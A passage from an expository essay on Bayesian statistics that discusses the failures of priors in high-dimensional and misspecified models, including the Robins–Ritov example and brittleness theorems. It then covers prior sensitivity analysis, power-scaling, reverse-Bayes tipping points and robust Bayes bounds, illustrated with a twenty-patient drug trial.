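All this is consistent with a theorem by Joseph Doob, which guarantees convergence to the truth except on a set of possibilities with zero prior probability. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* points out that this set can be very large when the unknown is a curve. The analyst's only assurance that the truth lies outside the set comes from their own prior, as with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. The essay adds that carefully chosen priors usually work, but that writing down one's beliefs as fully as possible does not guarantee such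 a prior.

### An average that hardly moves

*The trouble with Bayes (draft)* has a more practical example, in which 80 of 100 randomly chosen cancer patients survive. Almost anyone would put the survival rate at around 80%. But the essay's Bayesian models how survival depends on each patient's characteristics, using a prior that lets the unknown function vary irregularly from one kind of patient to another. The estimated average survival rate then stays close to 50%.

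A simplified version shows why. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics divide patients into 2²⁰, or about a million, types. Suppose the analyst gives each type its own survival rate, with independent flat priors. If the 100 patients are all of different types, the estimate rises from 1/2 to 2/3 for each of the 80 types with a survivor and falls to 1/3 for each of the other 20. The remaining million types stay at 1/2. The estimated average is therefore

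0.5 + (80 × 1/6 − 20 × 1/6) / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.50001

With 10,000 patients and the same survival rate, the estimate is still only about 50.1%. The prior for each type looks modest, but under these priors the average of a million independent rates is almost certain to be very near 50%, so together they form an extremely strong prior on the average. The estimate eventually converges, but only once the number of patients is comparable to the number of types.

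Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, finds the same hidden assumption in any prior that treats a long list of unknowns as independent. Such a prior implies that the first and second halves of the list have almost the same average. Few people who chose independence because they knew of no connection between the unknowns would bet heavily on that.

Making the function smoother doesn't help much. The essay finds that a prior smooth enough to follow the 80% also makes the function almost constant, so the characteristics hardly matter. Putting a prior on the smoothness also fails, because data from 100 patients can't determine it.

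The essay's author fixes this with a hierarchical prior. The analyst gives the overall average p a flat prior, then lets the types vary around p. In the simplified version, the posterior for p is Beta(81,21), with a mean of 79%, the same as if the analyst had ignored the characteristics. The author thinks this prior is closer to what people believe, and that seems right, since someone who knows little about a disease is unsure of its survival rate.

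But the problem returns when estimating survival in a subgroup. Suppose a complicated rule picks out half of the types, and 95% of patients in that half survive, compared with 65% of the rest. Under the repaired prior, any large collection of types averages close to p, so the estimates for both halves stay near 80%. A frequentist can average the outcomes of the sampled patients who meet the rule. The Bayesian analyst could add another layer to the prior for that rule, and perhaps for a hundred others, but the frequentist's method works for any rule chosen in advance. The author accepts that a reasonable person would dismiss some rules as ridiculous whatever the data showed, but doubts that anyone could build a prior to handle all the sensible ones.

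One commenter asked why a Bayesian would model the whole function when the question concerns only one group. The author replied that anyone with strong knowledge of the function would use it, and asked how an analyst should decide what to leave out. In practice, analysts decide based on the question, which works well but gives up the single consistent prior that the author was looking for.

### Robins and Ritov's example

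James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published the best-known example of this kind in 1997. In it, each type of patient has an unknown response rate and a known probability of appearing in the sample. The analyst wants to estimate the average response rate of the whole population.

Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 patients are easy to contact and appear in the sample with probability 0.9, while the other 1,000 appear with probability 0.1. The response rate is 40% in the first group and 80% in the second, so the true average is 60%. The sample will contain about 900 easy patients, of whom 360 responded, and 100 hard ones, of whom 80 responded. The plain average is 440 out of 1,000, or 44%. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects for this by dividing each response by the patient's probability of being sampled:

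(360/0.9 + 80/0.1) / 2,000 = 0.60

The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 4.4 points, compared with 1.6 for the plain average, but the plain average is off by 16 points.

With two groups, a Bayesian would estimate each rate separately and also get 60%. Robins and Ritov's population has so many types that the sample misses most of them, and the sampling probability varies among them in a complicated way. Because the sampling probabilities are known, they contribute only a constant factor to the likelihood, which cancels in Bayes' rule. If the prior treats the response rates as unrelated to the sampling probabilities, the analyst never uses those probabilities. With the hierarchical prior from the survival example, the estimate would be about 44%.

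*On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022), a blog post on the dispute, states the general result that no Bayesian estimator is uniformly consistent unless the prior for the response rates depends on the sampling probabilities. "Uniformly" means a given sample size guarantees a given accuracy whatever the response rates are. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is uniformly consistent as long as no sampling probability is too close to zero.

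The longest Bayesian reply appears in the comments on *The trouble with Bayes (draft)*. The commenter imagines treasure buried across an island and spies who can watch some places more easily than others. If the treasure's location is unrelated to how visible each place is to the spies, ignoring visibility is correct. Asking for a method that works wherever the treasure lies amounts to preparing for an opponent who buried it where the spies can't see, and a Bayesian who expects such an opponent should use a prior that links location to visibility. Another commenter answered that such links occur all the time without an opponent. For example, patients who are hard to contact may well be sicker, or healthier, than the rest.

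### Whether the repaired priors express beliefs

The two commenters agree that a prior linking response rates to sampling probabilities would work, but disagree about why anyone would adopt it. Linero's *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (2021) gives a reason based on belief. It shows that in many models with large numbers of unknowns, treating outcomes as unrelated to which data are missing implies near-certainty that selection bias is almost zero.

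In the example above, if a million types have independent response rates with a standard deviation of 0.29, and half of them are easy to contact, the prior standard deviation of the bias in the plain average is about 0.02 percentage points. A 16-point bias is then some 700 standard deviations from zero. Hardly anyone is that sure that easy-to-contact and hard-to-contact patients respond alike, so a prior that allows a link between ease of contact and response is closer to what people believe than one that assumes independence. Linero then builds priors that directly express sensible beliefs about selection bias.

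*Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022), a review, describes the same problem in studies of treatment effects. In these studies, the sampling probability corresponds to the propensity score, the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives the treatment. Modelling both the outcome and the propensity score can give good results in models with many variables, but the review finds no consensus on how to include the score in a Bayesian analysis.

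Ritov argues that other repairs can't represent anyone's beliefs. In one of his examples, an analyst estimates a weighted sum of a very long list of small quantities, each measured with noise. A natural prior shrinks most of the estimates almost to zero, and the small errors add up in the sum. A prior that ties the quantities to the sum's weights fixes this, but the analyst then needs a different prior for each sum, even though the quantities are the same.

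His other main example is regression with many more predictors than observations. Good estimates require a prior under which the number of predictors that matter grows with the sample size. But someone who expected a thousand observations and receives a million has learnt nothing about the predictors from the sample size alone. Ritov does not object to using such priors for calculation, but he claims that this is a frequentist procedure in Bayesian form, and that the resulting posterior does not represent anyone's belief after seeing the data.

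In *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (2012), Ritov, Bickel and colleagues had already described a "pragmatic Bayesian" who accepts data-dependent priors and wouldn't be troubled by this. That position is consistent for someone who wants only a regularizing prior. The statistician Larry Wasserman, who with Robins defended the original example against the economist Christopher Sims in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012), doesn't object to the results either. In *Wasserman on Wasserman* (2013), he welcomes Bayesian procedures with good frequentist properties but calls them "frequentist inference in Bayesian clothing".

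Both sides are partly right. A prior that allows for selection bias can be an honest belief, and arguably a better one than assuming independence. But a prior can't be an honest belief if it changes with the question or the sample size, because the analyst's knowledge of the quantities hasn't changed.

### The best wrong answer

All the examples so far assume that the model includes the true distribution. When it doesn't, the posterior usually converges on the distribution in the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one. That distribution is the best available approximation on average, but it can be very poor for a particular question.

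Suppose an analyst assumes that individual falls in blood pressure follow a normal curve, but they follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. With enough data, the analyst will estimate the mean and standard deviation correctly. The normal curve then implies that about one patient in 16,000 will be more than four standard deviations from the mean, when the true figure is about one in 160. No prior on the mean and standard deviation can correct this, because every curve in the model has the same thin tails. Owhadi and colleagues give an extreme case in which the normal curve understates the chance of a result six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of 14 million, though they add that a modest amount of data would expose such a poor fit.

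Credible intervals can become less likely to contain the true value as the data grow. Suppose hospitals' response rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, but the model treats all patients as independent. With 2,000 patients from ten hospitals, the 95% interval will contain the true average about 41% of the time. With 20,000 patients from ten hospitals, that falls to about 14%, because the interval shrinks while the variation between hospitals remains.

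The standard Bayesian response to a wrong model is to check its predictions and improve it. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, offer an alternative for models that are only slightly wrong. The analyst conditions on having seen something close to the observed data, rather than exactly those data. This is roughly equivalent to raising the likelihood to a power below 1, as a power prior does with earlier trials. One version uses the power *a*/(*a*+*n*), where *n* is the number of observations, so that the data never count for more than *a* observations. This deliberately preserves some of the prior's influence, because a slightly wrong model doesn't justify unlimited confidence. If *a* is 200 and 60% of patients keep responding, the weight on the doctor's Beta(6,14) never falls below one-eleventh, and the estimate settles at about 57%.

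The analyst still has to choose *a*, which can mean fitting the model dozens of times, as Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026) note in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*. Coarsening often worked well in their experiments, but it has no formal guarantee of correctness and failed in some simple cases.

### Brittleness

Owhadi and colleagues also studied models that are wrong by a tiny amount. They measured the difference between two distributions by total variation distance, the largest gap between their probabilities for any event. Their theorem covers data measured on a continuous scale with high enough precision. For almost any such model and prior, and any value that the model allows, there is another model and prior, as close as you like to the first, whose posterior estimate is near that value. This is true for any number of observations.

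Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, explain the mechanism with four observations between 0 and 1, at 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40. Their model is a family of beta curves with mean θ, and with a flat prior the posterior mean of θ is 0.26. They then cut notches in every curve with θ below 0.99, so that its density is zero at those four points. The notches can be so narrow that the total variation distance between the original and notched curves is negligible. But the data now have zero likelihood under every notched curve, so the posterior moves entirely to values of θ above 0.99. Under the unaltered curve at 0.99, the probability of four observations at or below 0.40 is about 10⁻³⁸.

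Wallstrom and Higdon accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice. They argue that nobody could know where to place the notches before seeing the data, or would believe in them afterwards. A LessWrong discussion, *Comments on "When Bayesian Inference Shatters"?*, raises the same objection and adds that total variation distance counts some pathological models as close to sensible ones.

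In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015), a later guest post, Owhadi and Scovel agree that the worst priors depend on the data, but say that this is true of any sensitivity analysis that searches for the most extreme posterior after the data are in. Their paper with Sullivan also tests whether ruling out priors that make the data nearly impossible would help. They consider an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 and fix only its expected mean, at 3/8. Before any data, no prior that meets this condition can give more than a 50% probability to a value above 3/4. They then let the probability that each distribution gives the observed data differ from a benchmark by up to a factor of α in either direction. If α is 1, every distribution makes the data equally probable, so nobody learns anything and the limit stays at 50%. The limit rises to 80% if α is 2 and to 99% if α is 10. They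 conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

That conclusion applies when the analyst fixes a few features of the prior and lets everything else vary. The theorem shows that two models a small total variation distance apart can still disagree after the data arrive. It doesn't show that two priors people actually hold will give very different answers.

Owhadi and colleagues find that inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, and they suggest coarser models for continuous data. On this account, inference from the twenty patients is robust, because each patient either responds or doesn't, so there is no continuous density in which to cut a notch. Changing a response rate from 30% to 31% raises the probability of 12 responses by about a third, but no change that small can make the result impossible.

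## Testing a conclusion by changing the prior

Hardly anyone would hold the priors that the brittleness theorem relies on. A more practical test, called prior sensitivity analysis, is to replace the analyst's prior with others that someone might reasonably hold and check whether the conclusion changes.

### Planning the comparison

The analyst first states which conclusion is being tested, because changing the prior always changes some number in the results. Suppose a company will use the trial of twenty patients to decide whether to run a larger one. It will run the larger trial if the probability that the response rate is above 40% exceeds 0.9.

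When α and β are whole numbers, the analyst can calculate this probability exactly. The chance that a quantity with a Beta(α, β) distribution exceeds 40% equals the chance of at most α−1 successes in α+β−1 trials with a 40% success rate. For the doctor's posterior, Beta(18,22), that means at most 17 successes in 39 trials, which has a probability of 0.735. For the colleague's, Beta(13,9), the probability is 0.965. The company would go ahead on the colleague's analysis but not on the doctor's.

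The analyst should choose the alternative priors before the data come in, with a reason for each. Afterwards, it is too easy to keep only those that agree with the main result. The FDA asks sponsors to describe the planned alternatives when they submit the design, and suggests varying how much the analysis borrows from earlier data. For this trial, the list might be:

- the flat prior, to show the result without outside knowledge;
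- the Student's t curve that matched the doctor's quartiles, to test the choice of a beta curve;
- the 72 earlier patients at a discounting factor of 0.1 instead of 0.25, in case they are less relevant than the analyst thought;
- an equal mixture of the doctor's prior and the flat one, in case the doctor's experience doesn't apply to this drug;
- the second doctor's Beta(14,6), to include an optimistic opinion.

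After the trial, the analyst refits the model with each prior, keeping the data and likelihood the same. The analyst then checks whether the conclusion named at the start holds under each prior, and reports every run.

Comparing priors can also show which part of a prior matters. The t curve has a much heavier upper tail than the beta curve, but it raises the probability of a rate above 40% only from 73% to 77%. The company's decision therefore depends little on the shape of the tail of the doctor's prior, and much more on how many patients the doctor's experience counts as.

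Some of this work is possible before the trial starts. Under the flat prior, the company goes ahead if at least 11 of the 20 patients respond. Under the doctor's prior, it needs at least 15. If 11 to 14 patients respond, the choice between the two priors will decide whether the company goes ahead. The probability of this is 6% under the doctor's prior and 19% under the flat one. If the company finds this risk too high, it can enrol more patients.

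Software can generate alternative priors automatically, but someone still has to justify them. The R package *bayprior* refits a model over a grid of values for the prior's parameters and ranks them by how far they move the posterior. Its worked example, a simulated cancer trial, also compares an enthusiastic prior with a sceptical one. A sceptical prior is supposed to be centred on the value that represents no benefit. The trial's null hypothesis is a response rate of 30%, but the example centres the sceptical prior on 20%. There may be a good reason for the lower value, but readers would want to know what it is.

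### Scaling the prior up and down

Refitting a complicated model can take hours, and many analysts use default priors without knowing which ones need checking. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) describes a quick first check, implemented in the R package priorsense. The check raises the prior density to a power α, which flattens the prior when α is below 1 and sharpens it when α is above 1.

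A normal prior keeps its mean, and its standard deviation is divided by √α. A Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(αa−α+1, αb−α+1), so the doctor's Beta(6,14) becomes Beta(5α+1, 13α+1). Its peak stays at a response rate of 28%.

| Power | Scaled prior | Posterior after 12 of 20 respond | Posterior mean | Probability that the rate exceeds 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Beta(3.5,7.5) | Beta(15.5,15.5) | 0.50 | 87% |
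| 1 | Beta(6,14) | Beta(18,22) | 0.45 | 73% |
| 2 | Beta(11,27) | Beta(23,35) | 0.40 | 47% |

Halving or doubling the power to which the doctor's prior is raised moves the posterior mean by about five percentage points, or roughly two-thirds of the posterior standard deviation. This is well above the threshold Kallioinen and colleagues suggest, which for a normal posterior corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations for the same change in power.

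Power-scaling can't detect dependence on a flat prior, because a flat prior raised to any power is still flat. The colleague's analysis would therefore pass the check, even though its conclusion depends on the prior as much as the doctor's does. Scaling also can't move the prior's peak, so it doesn't test whether the doctor was right to expect a rate near 30%. Kallioinen and colleagues accept that passing the check rules out only sensitivity to power-scaling.

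In a hierarchical model, the analyst should scale only the top-level priors, such as the prior on how much response rates vary between hospitals. Scaling the distribution of the hospital rates as well would change those rates twice, possibly in opposite directions.

### Reweighting instead of refitting

Most Bayesian software represents the posterior by several thousand random draws of the parameters. To see what a different prior would have given, the analyst can keep the same draws and count some of them more heavily. This technique is called importance sampling. The original posterior is proportional to p(θ) × p(y | θ), and the new one to p(θ)^α × p(y | θ). The likelihood cancels when the second is divided by the first, so the weight on each draw is

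w = p(θ)^(α−1)

and the new posterior mean is the weighted average Σwθ / Σw. The program never has to evaluate the likelihood again.

In the drug example, suppose the analyst raises the doctor's prior to the power 0.5. A draw with a response rate of 60% then gets 3.9 times the weight of a draw at 45%, because the original prior had made such high draws rare. A draw at 30% gets 0.57 times the weight of one at 45%. With enough draws, the weighted average moves from 0.45 to 0.50, the same result as a full refit.

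The method becomes unreliable when a few draws carry most of the weight. At a power of 0.5, 4,000 draws from the doctor's posterior provide about as much information as 2,100 unweighted draws. At a power of 0.2 they provide as much as about 40, and below roughly 0.15 the variance of the weights is infinite. The colleague's flat prior corresponds to a power of zero, so getting the colleague's result requires fitting the model again. The flat-prior posterior puts 29% of its probability on response rates above 65%, but only 0.5% of the doctor's draws fall in that range.

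To limit this problem, Kallioinen and colleagues' priorsense package raises the prior to powers within 1% of 1, where the weights hardly vary, and measures sensitivity as a rate of change. It also fits a curve to the largest weights, which smooths them and shows when the estimate is untrustworthy. If it is, the program can try to shift the draws towards the new posterior, or the analyst can refit the model.

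### Conflict or weak data

A prior can influence the result because it disagrees with informative data or because the data contain little information. These problems call for different responses. Scaling both the prior and the likelihood, by raising each in turn to a power, helps to distinguish them. Raising the likelihood to the power 2, for example, is like observing every patient twice.

The drug trial shows the pattern for prior-data conflict, in which strengthening the prior and strengthening the likelihood move the posterior mean in opposite directions. Raising the power on the prior from 0.5 to 1 to 2 lowers the mean from 0.50 to 0.45 to 0.40, while the same changes to the power on the likelihood raise it from 0.40 to 0.45 to 0.50.

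With weak data, the likelihood has little effect on the posterior. Kallioinen and colleagues imagine a researcher who believes a rare event happens about once in 1,000 cases and then sees none in 100 cases. If the prior is Beta(1,999), the posterior mean is 0.091%. Raising the power on the likelihood from 0.5 to 2 moves the posterior mean only from 0.095% to 0.083%, while the same change to the prior moves it from 0.166% to 0.048%. Making the prior vaguer wouldn't help, because 100 cases provide little information about an event this rare. The researcher needs more cases or a better justification for the prior.

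In one case study, Kallioinen and colleagues predict body fat from 13 measurements and give every coefficient the same normal prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their check finds a conflict between the prior and the data only for wrist size. Wrists vary far less than waists, so a one-centimetre difference in wrist size goes with a larger difference in body fat. This made the prior tight for the wrist coefficient, although it was loose for others. When they rescaled the prior to suit each measurement, the estimated wrist coefficient went from −1.45 to −1.86.

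Another case study uses six measurements to separate 100 genuine banknotes from 100 forgeries. They separate the two groups perfectly, so the data put no upper limit on the size of the coefficients. Most of the coefficients are sensitive to the prior but not to the likelihood, whatever prior the analyst picks.

Potter, Everett and colleagues (2025) used the check in *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* to compare models of when aggressive episodes occur among 70 young psychiatric inpatients with autism. A model that estimated each patient separately was highly sensitive to the prior for patients with few recorded episodes, and 17 patients had none. A hierarchical model that shared information between patients was robust to changes in the prior, though this doesn't prove that the patients are similar enough to justify the sharing.

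The check can also miss changes in other parts of a model. In a study of children with ear infections, an unreasonable prior on the variation between children triggered a warning for that parameter only. When Kallioinen and colleagues refitted the model with more sensible priors, the estimated treatment effects changed too, which a small change in the power had not revealed. If a decision depends on the treatment effect, a full refit is the safer test.

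A warning is also no reason to keep adjusting the prior until the warning disappears. In the blog post *How strong is the influence of the priors I have choosen*, De Maeyer (2024) analyses simulated fluency scores for 36 Spanish students who watched the sitcom *Friends* with or without subtitles. Under the first priors, the expected average was about 100 for every group at every test, and the check gave conflict warnings for six of the model's ten parameters. De Maeyer then chose wider priors under which scores were expected to rise over the semester, and all the warnings disappeared. The new priors are plausible, since students probably improve with practice. But De Maeyer chose them after seeing the first results, so passing the second check is weak evidence that they describe what anyone knew beforehand.

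Kallioinen and colleagues recommend the check for finding priors that were set by mistake, such as a default prior on the wrong scale. They add that if a prior is based on real knowledge, changing it may be inappropriate even when it conflicts with the data. If Beta(6,14) records the doctor's experience accurately, the conflict is a finding about the drug or the patients, and widening the prior would hide it.

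### Which prior would change the decision?

Trying a few alternative priors doesn't show whether the decision would change under the priors between them. The analyst can instead start from the decision, work out which prior would be just enough to reverse it, and ask whether anyone could defend that prior.

The company's decision flips when the doctor's prior, Beta(6,14), is raised to a power of about 0.36, which gives Beta(2.8,5.7). This new prior gives the drug a 15% chance of helping more than half of patients, compared with 3% under the original. The analyst can therefore ask the doctor whether the odds against the drug being that effective are thirty to one or closer to six to one. A doctor who would accept six to one has no strong objection to the larger trial.

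The decision can also flip if the prior keeps its weight of twenty patients but its mean rises from 30% to just over 40%. If the prior came from the earlier trial at a discounting factor of 0.25, at least 29 of that trial's 72 patients would have had to respond, instead of 20. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 12.5 percentage points, or about 2.4 standard errors, but a difference between the two groups of patients could.

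Gu, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials*, call this a tipping point analysis. They recommend applying it to the most influential outside source, which the analyst finds by leaving out one source at a time. If a small shift in that source flips the conclusion, the conclusion is fragile.

I. J. Good proposed reasoning backwards from posterior to prior in 1950. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) retells his example about extrasensory perception. Suppose someone guesses a series of random digits and gets every one right. Perfect extrasensory perception would make this certain, while luck alone gives a 1 in 10 chance for each digit. After three correct guesses, anyone who gave extrasensory perception prior odds below 1 in 1,000 can still think luck more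 likely. After twenty, that requires prior odds below 1 in 10²⁰. Even if believers and sceptics never agree on a prior, they can agree on which prior odds each side has to defend.

Robert Matthews, a co-author of the review, developed a version for estimated effects in 2001. Suppose a study finds an effect x with standard error s, and its 95% interval excludes zero. A sceptic has a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ. The posterior mean is then xτ²/(τ²+s²), and the posterior standard deviation is sτ/√(τ²+s²). The sceptic's 95% credible interval just touches zero when the mean is 1.96 times the standard deviation. Solving for τ gives

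τ = s / √(z²/1.96² − 1)

where z is x/s. The range from −1.96τ to 1.96τ is called the critical prior interval. A sceptic whose own 95% range is narrower can remain unconvinced, while one whose range is wider should accept that there is an effect.

Held and colleagues use seven trials of steroids for patients in hospital with COVID-19 as their running example. The combined odds ratio for death was 0.66, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.82. On the log scale, x is −0.42 and s is about 0.11, which gives a critical prior interval of about −0.13 to 0.13. To remain unconvinced, a sceptic would have needed to be 95% sure before the trials that the odds ratio was between 0.88 and 1.14. Few doctors could have justified ruling out a larger effect at that point.

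The survey of beautiful parents fares much worse. Its estimate of 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.3, gives a critical prior interval of about 9 points either side of zero. The known differences between groups are far smaller, so almost everyone familiar with the subject can reject the finding without agreeing on an exact prior.

Some statisticians object that working backwards lets an analyst choose whichever prior produces the desired answer. Held and colleagues cite this objection from O'Hagan and Forster's textbook and reply that such cheating isn't inevitable. The objection would be right if the analyst then used Beta(2.8,5.7) as the main prior. In a tipping point analysis, that prior is only a benchmark, and the argument depends on outside evidence about whether the prior is believable.

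### Bayes factors at every prior width

This kind of check matters more for Bayes factors than for estimates, because Bayes factors depend on the prior's width even in large samples. The natural way to present them is as a curve, plotting the Bayes factor against the prior's width. This usually requires refitting the model at every width. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues, April 2026) shows how to recover the whole curve from one extra fit.

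The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the Bayes factor for the alternative over the null in the usual way at one width, τ₀.
2. Fit the alternative again, this time treating the width τ as unknown, with a flat prior over the range of interest.
3. Estimate the posterior density of τ from the draws.
4. Calculate the Bayes factor at any other width from the formula

BF(τ) = BF(τ₀) × p(τ | y) / p(τ₀ | y)

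The formula works because the posterior density of τ is proportional to its prior density times the probability of the data at that width. The prior on τ is uniform, so the ratio of the posterior densities at two widths equals the ratio of the probabilities of the data at those widths. The null model doesn't involve τ, so switching from one width to the other changes the Bayes factor by the same ratio.

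In the earlier example of 100 observations with an average of 0.2, the Bayes factor for the alternative is 0.72 when the width τ is 1, which slightly favours the null. The posterior density of τ is 1.86 times as high at 0.5 as at 1, so the Bayes factor at a width of 0.5 is 0.72 × 1.86 = 1.34, which slightly favours the alternative.

The accuracy of the curve depends on the third step. In one test, an ordinary smoothed histogram of the draws was wrong by as much as 10% to 20% at the ends of the range. Bartoš and colleagues recommend an estimator that also uses the effect size in each draw. It compares how probable that effect size is under the width of interest and under the draw's own width. Given the effect size, the likelihood is the same for both widths, so it cancels, as it does in power-scaling. This estimator stayed within 1% to 2% of the exact answer and needed only about 3,000 draws.

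In a meta-analysis that averaged over four models, refitting at ten prior widths took about 13 minutes, while the new method took less than one. The time saved matters more for models that take hours to fit. The method works best with one or two features of the prior at a time, because densities are hard to estimate in more dimensions.

That meta-analysis covered nine experiments that the psychologist Daryl Bem published in 2011, which seemed to show people sensing the future. The Bayes factor in favour of an effect exceeded 100 at almost every prior width, so the conclusion would have looked robust in a sensitivity analysis that varied only the width. Bartoš and colleagues then allowed for publication bias, journals' preference for positive results, by averaging over 36 models. The Bayes factor fell to about 1 or below at every width, so the choice of model mattered far more than the width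 of the prior.

Another shortcut is to reweight the draws from the original fit. *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison* (2026) tests this on a cosmological model. Switching one parameter to a uniform prior lowered the log probability of the data by about 2.8, enough to change a Bayes factor about 17-fold. A full run with the new prior took 1,056 hours of processor time, while reweighting the old draws took 0.16 hours. The two estimates agreed within their stated errors, although the error on the reweighted estimate was much larger.

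### What to report

Several guidelines recommend publishing such checks. Researchers who follow WAMBS, a ten-point checklist that Sarah Depaoli and Rens van de Schoot published in 2017, check whether their results differ from those under uninformative priors and whether they stay stable when the priors change. John Kruschke's Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines (BARG), from 2021, include sensitivity analysis as a step in reporting.

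The FDA's draft gives more specific advice for trials that borrow earlier data. A sponsor whose main analysis uses an informative prior should show the posterior under priors that borrow more or less, and report any conflict between the prior and the data. In the final discussion, the sponsor should also comment on how much the conclusions depend on the prior.

According to Gu and colleagues, regulators ask for sensitivity analyses but offer no template for choosing them or interpreting them together. Their framework has eight analyses, grouped under three questions: whether it was appropriate to combine the data sources, what the outside data added, and whether the conclusion holds under other assumptions. Besides changing the prior, it includes an analysis without the outside data and one with a different model of the outcome. Gu and colleagues want any disagreement among the results reported,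 because it shows which assumptions matter most.

Kallioinen and colleagues write that empirical studies seldom report sensitivity analyses, citing a 2017 review by van de Schoot and others. That review came out before priorsense and most of the current guidance, so it can't show whether practice has improved. Kallioinen and colleagues blame a lack of methods that fit easily into analysts' existing work. If they are right, the newer software should help, but it won't help analysts who don't want to know whether their conclusions depend on the prior.

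A useful report of the company's trial would give the probabilities as well as the decisions. Discounting the earlier patients more heavily gives a probability of 89.1%, and the equal mixture gives 90.1%. These results support opposite decisions, although the evidence is almost equally strong in both cases. The mixture's result would also drop below 90% if the starting weight on the doctor's prior were 51% instead of 50%.

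The report could then conclude, "The trial alone supports going ahead, but the combined evidence does not if the 72 earlier patients together count for more than about six or seven new ones." The full results would follow, starting with the planned main analysis.

| Prior | Reason for including it | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval | Probability that the rate exceeds 40% | Go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
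| Doctor's, Beta(6,14) | Main analysis | 45% | 30% to 60% | 73.5% | No |
| Student's t on log odds | Same quartiles, heavier tails | 48% | 30% to 70% | 77% | No |
| Earlier trial at a factor of 0.1, Beta(3,6.2) | Earlier patients may be less relevant | 51% | 34% to 69% | 89.1% | No |
| Equal mixture of doctor's and flat | Doctor's experience may not apply | 55% | 34% to 77% | 90.1% | Yes |
| Flat, Beta(1,1) | No outside knowledge | 59% | 38% to 78% | 96.5% | Yes |
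| Second doctor's, Beta(14,6) | Optimistic expert opinion | 65% | 50% to 79% | 99.9% | Yes |

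## Bounds over a whole set of priors, and the limits of sensitivity analysis

The company's report compared six priors, but the doctor might hold a different one. Robust Bayesian analysis starts from a whole set of priors and calculates the lowest and highest answers that any of them can give. The statistician James Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines the subject as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. If the lowest and highest answers lead to the same decision, it doesn't matter which prior in the set is right.

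### Leaving a fifth of the prior open

A common way to build the set is to trust the elicited prior only partly. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, write each prior in the set as

π(θ) = (1−ε) × π₀(θ) + ε × q(θ)

where π₀ is the elicited prior, ε is the amount of error in it that the analyst thinks possible, and q is the "contamination", which can vary. The mixture prior in the company's report had this form too, but there q was always the flat prior.

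Suppose the analyst gives 80% of the weight to the doctor's Beta(6,14) and leaves the other 20% to any distribution at all. After 12 of 20 patients respond, the company wants the range of possible answers for the probability that the response rate is above 40%. Four numbers determine it:

- m₀ = 0.0183, the probability that the doctor's prior gave to 12 responders;
- P₀ = 0.735, the probability of a rate above 40% under the doctor's posterior;
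- L₁ = 0.180, the largest likelihood at any rate above 40%, which occurs at 60%;
- L₂ = 0.0355, the largest likelihood at any rate of 40% or less, which occurs at 40%.

To push the answer up as far as possible, q should put all its probability on the rate above 40% that best predicts the data. To push it down, q should do the same among the rates that don't exceed 40%. Bayes' rule then gives

highest = [(1−ε)m₀P₀ + εL₁] / [(1−ε)m₀ + εL₁] = 0.92

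lowest = (1−ε)m₀P₀ / [(1−ε)m₀ + εL₂] = 0.49

The company will run the larger trial only if this probability exceeds 0.9, so some priors in the set support the trial and others don't. By the same formula, the highest probability stays below 0.9 for any q as long as ε is under about 14%, so contamination below that level can't change the doctor's "no".

The priors at the two ends are very strange. The one that gives 0.92 puts a 20% probability on the response rate being exactly 60%, the rate the trial later observed. The one that gives 0.49 puts the same probability on exactly 40%, the company's threshold. No doctor would hold either opinion, and nobody could have picked out the first prior before seeing the data. A set that allows any distribution always includes such priors, and they set the bounds.

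The obvious remedy is to restrict q. Sivaganesan and Berger worked out the ranges for contaminations with a single peak. Suppose q must peak where the doctor's prior does, at a response rate of 28%. Any such q is an average of flat distributions that each run from 28% to some other value, so the analyst only has to search over that other value. The highest answer comes from a flat distribution between 28% and about 75%, and the lowest from one between 28% and 40%. The range shrinks to between 0.62 and 0.86, and the company's decision is now "no" under every prior in the set. This conclusion is much stronger than the six-row table could support, but it depends on agreeing that 20% is enough doubt and that it is fair to require a single peak.

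### A bound on the probability of no effect

In hypothesis testing, even a very broad set of priors can lead to a firm conclusion. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, consider an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero. Its p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there is no effect, is 0.05, which researchers usually count as evidence of an effect. Berger and Sellke give the null hypothesis of no effect a prior probability of one-half and allow any distribution of the other half over the non-zero effects.

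The prior most favorable to the alternative puts all its probability on the effect that fits the data best, which is the estimate itself. The data are exp(1.96²/2), or 6.8, times as probable under that effect as under no effect. If the null and the alternative start out equally probable, the posterior probability of the null is at least 1/(1+6.8), or 12.8%, more than twice the p-value of 0.05. Nobody could have written down the prior that gives this bound in advance, and restricting the set to more reasonable priors raises it.

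| Priors allowed for a non-zero effect | Lowest probability of the null, p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 12.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Symmetric about zero | 22.7% | 6.8% | 0.9% |
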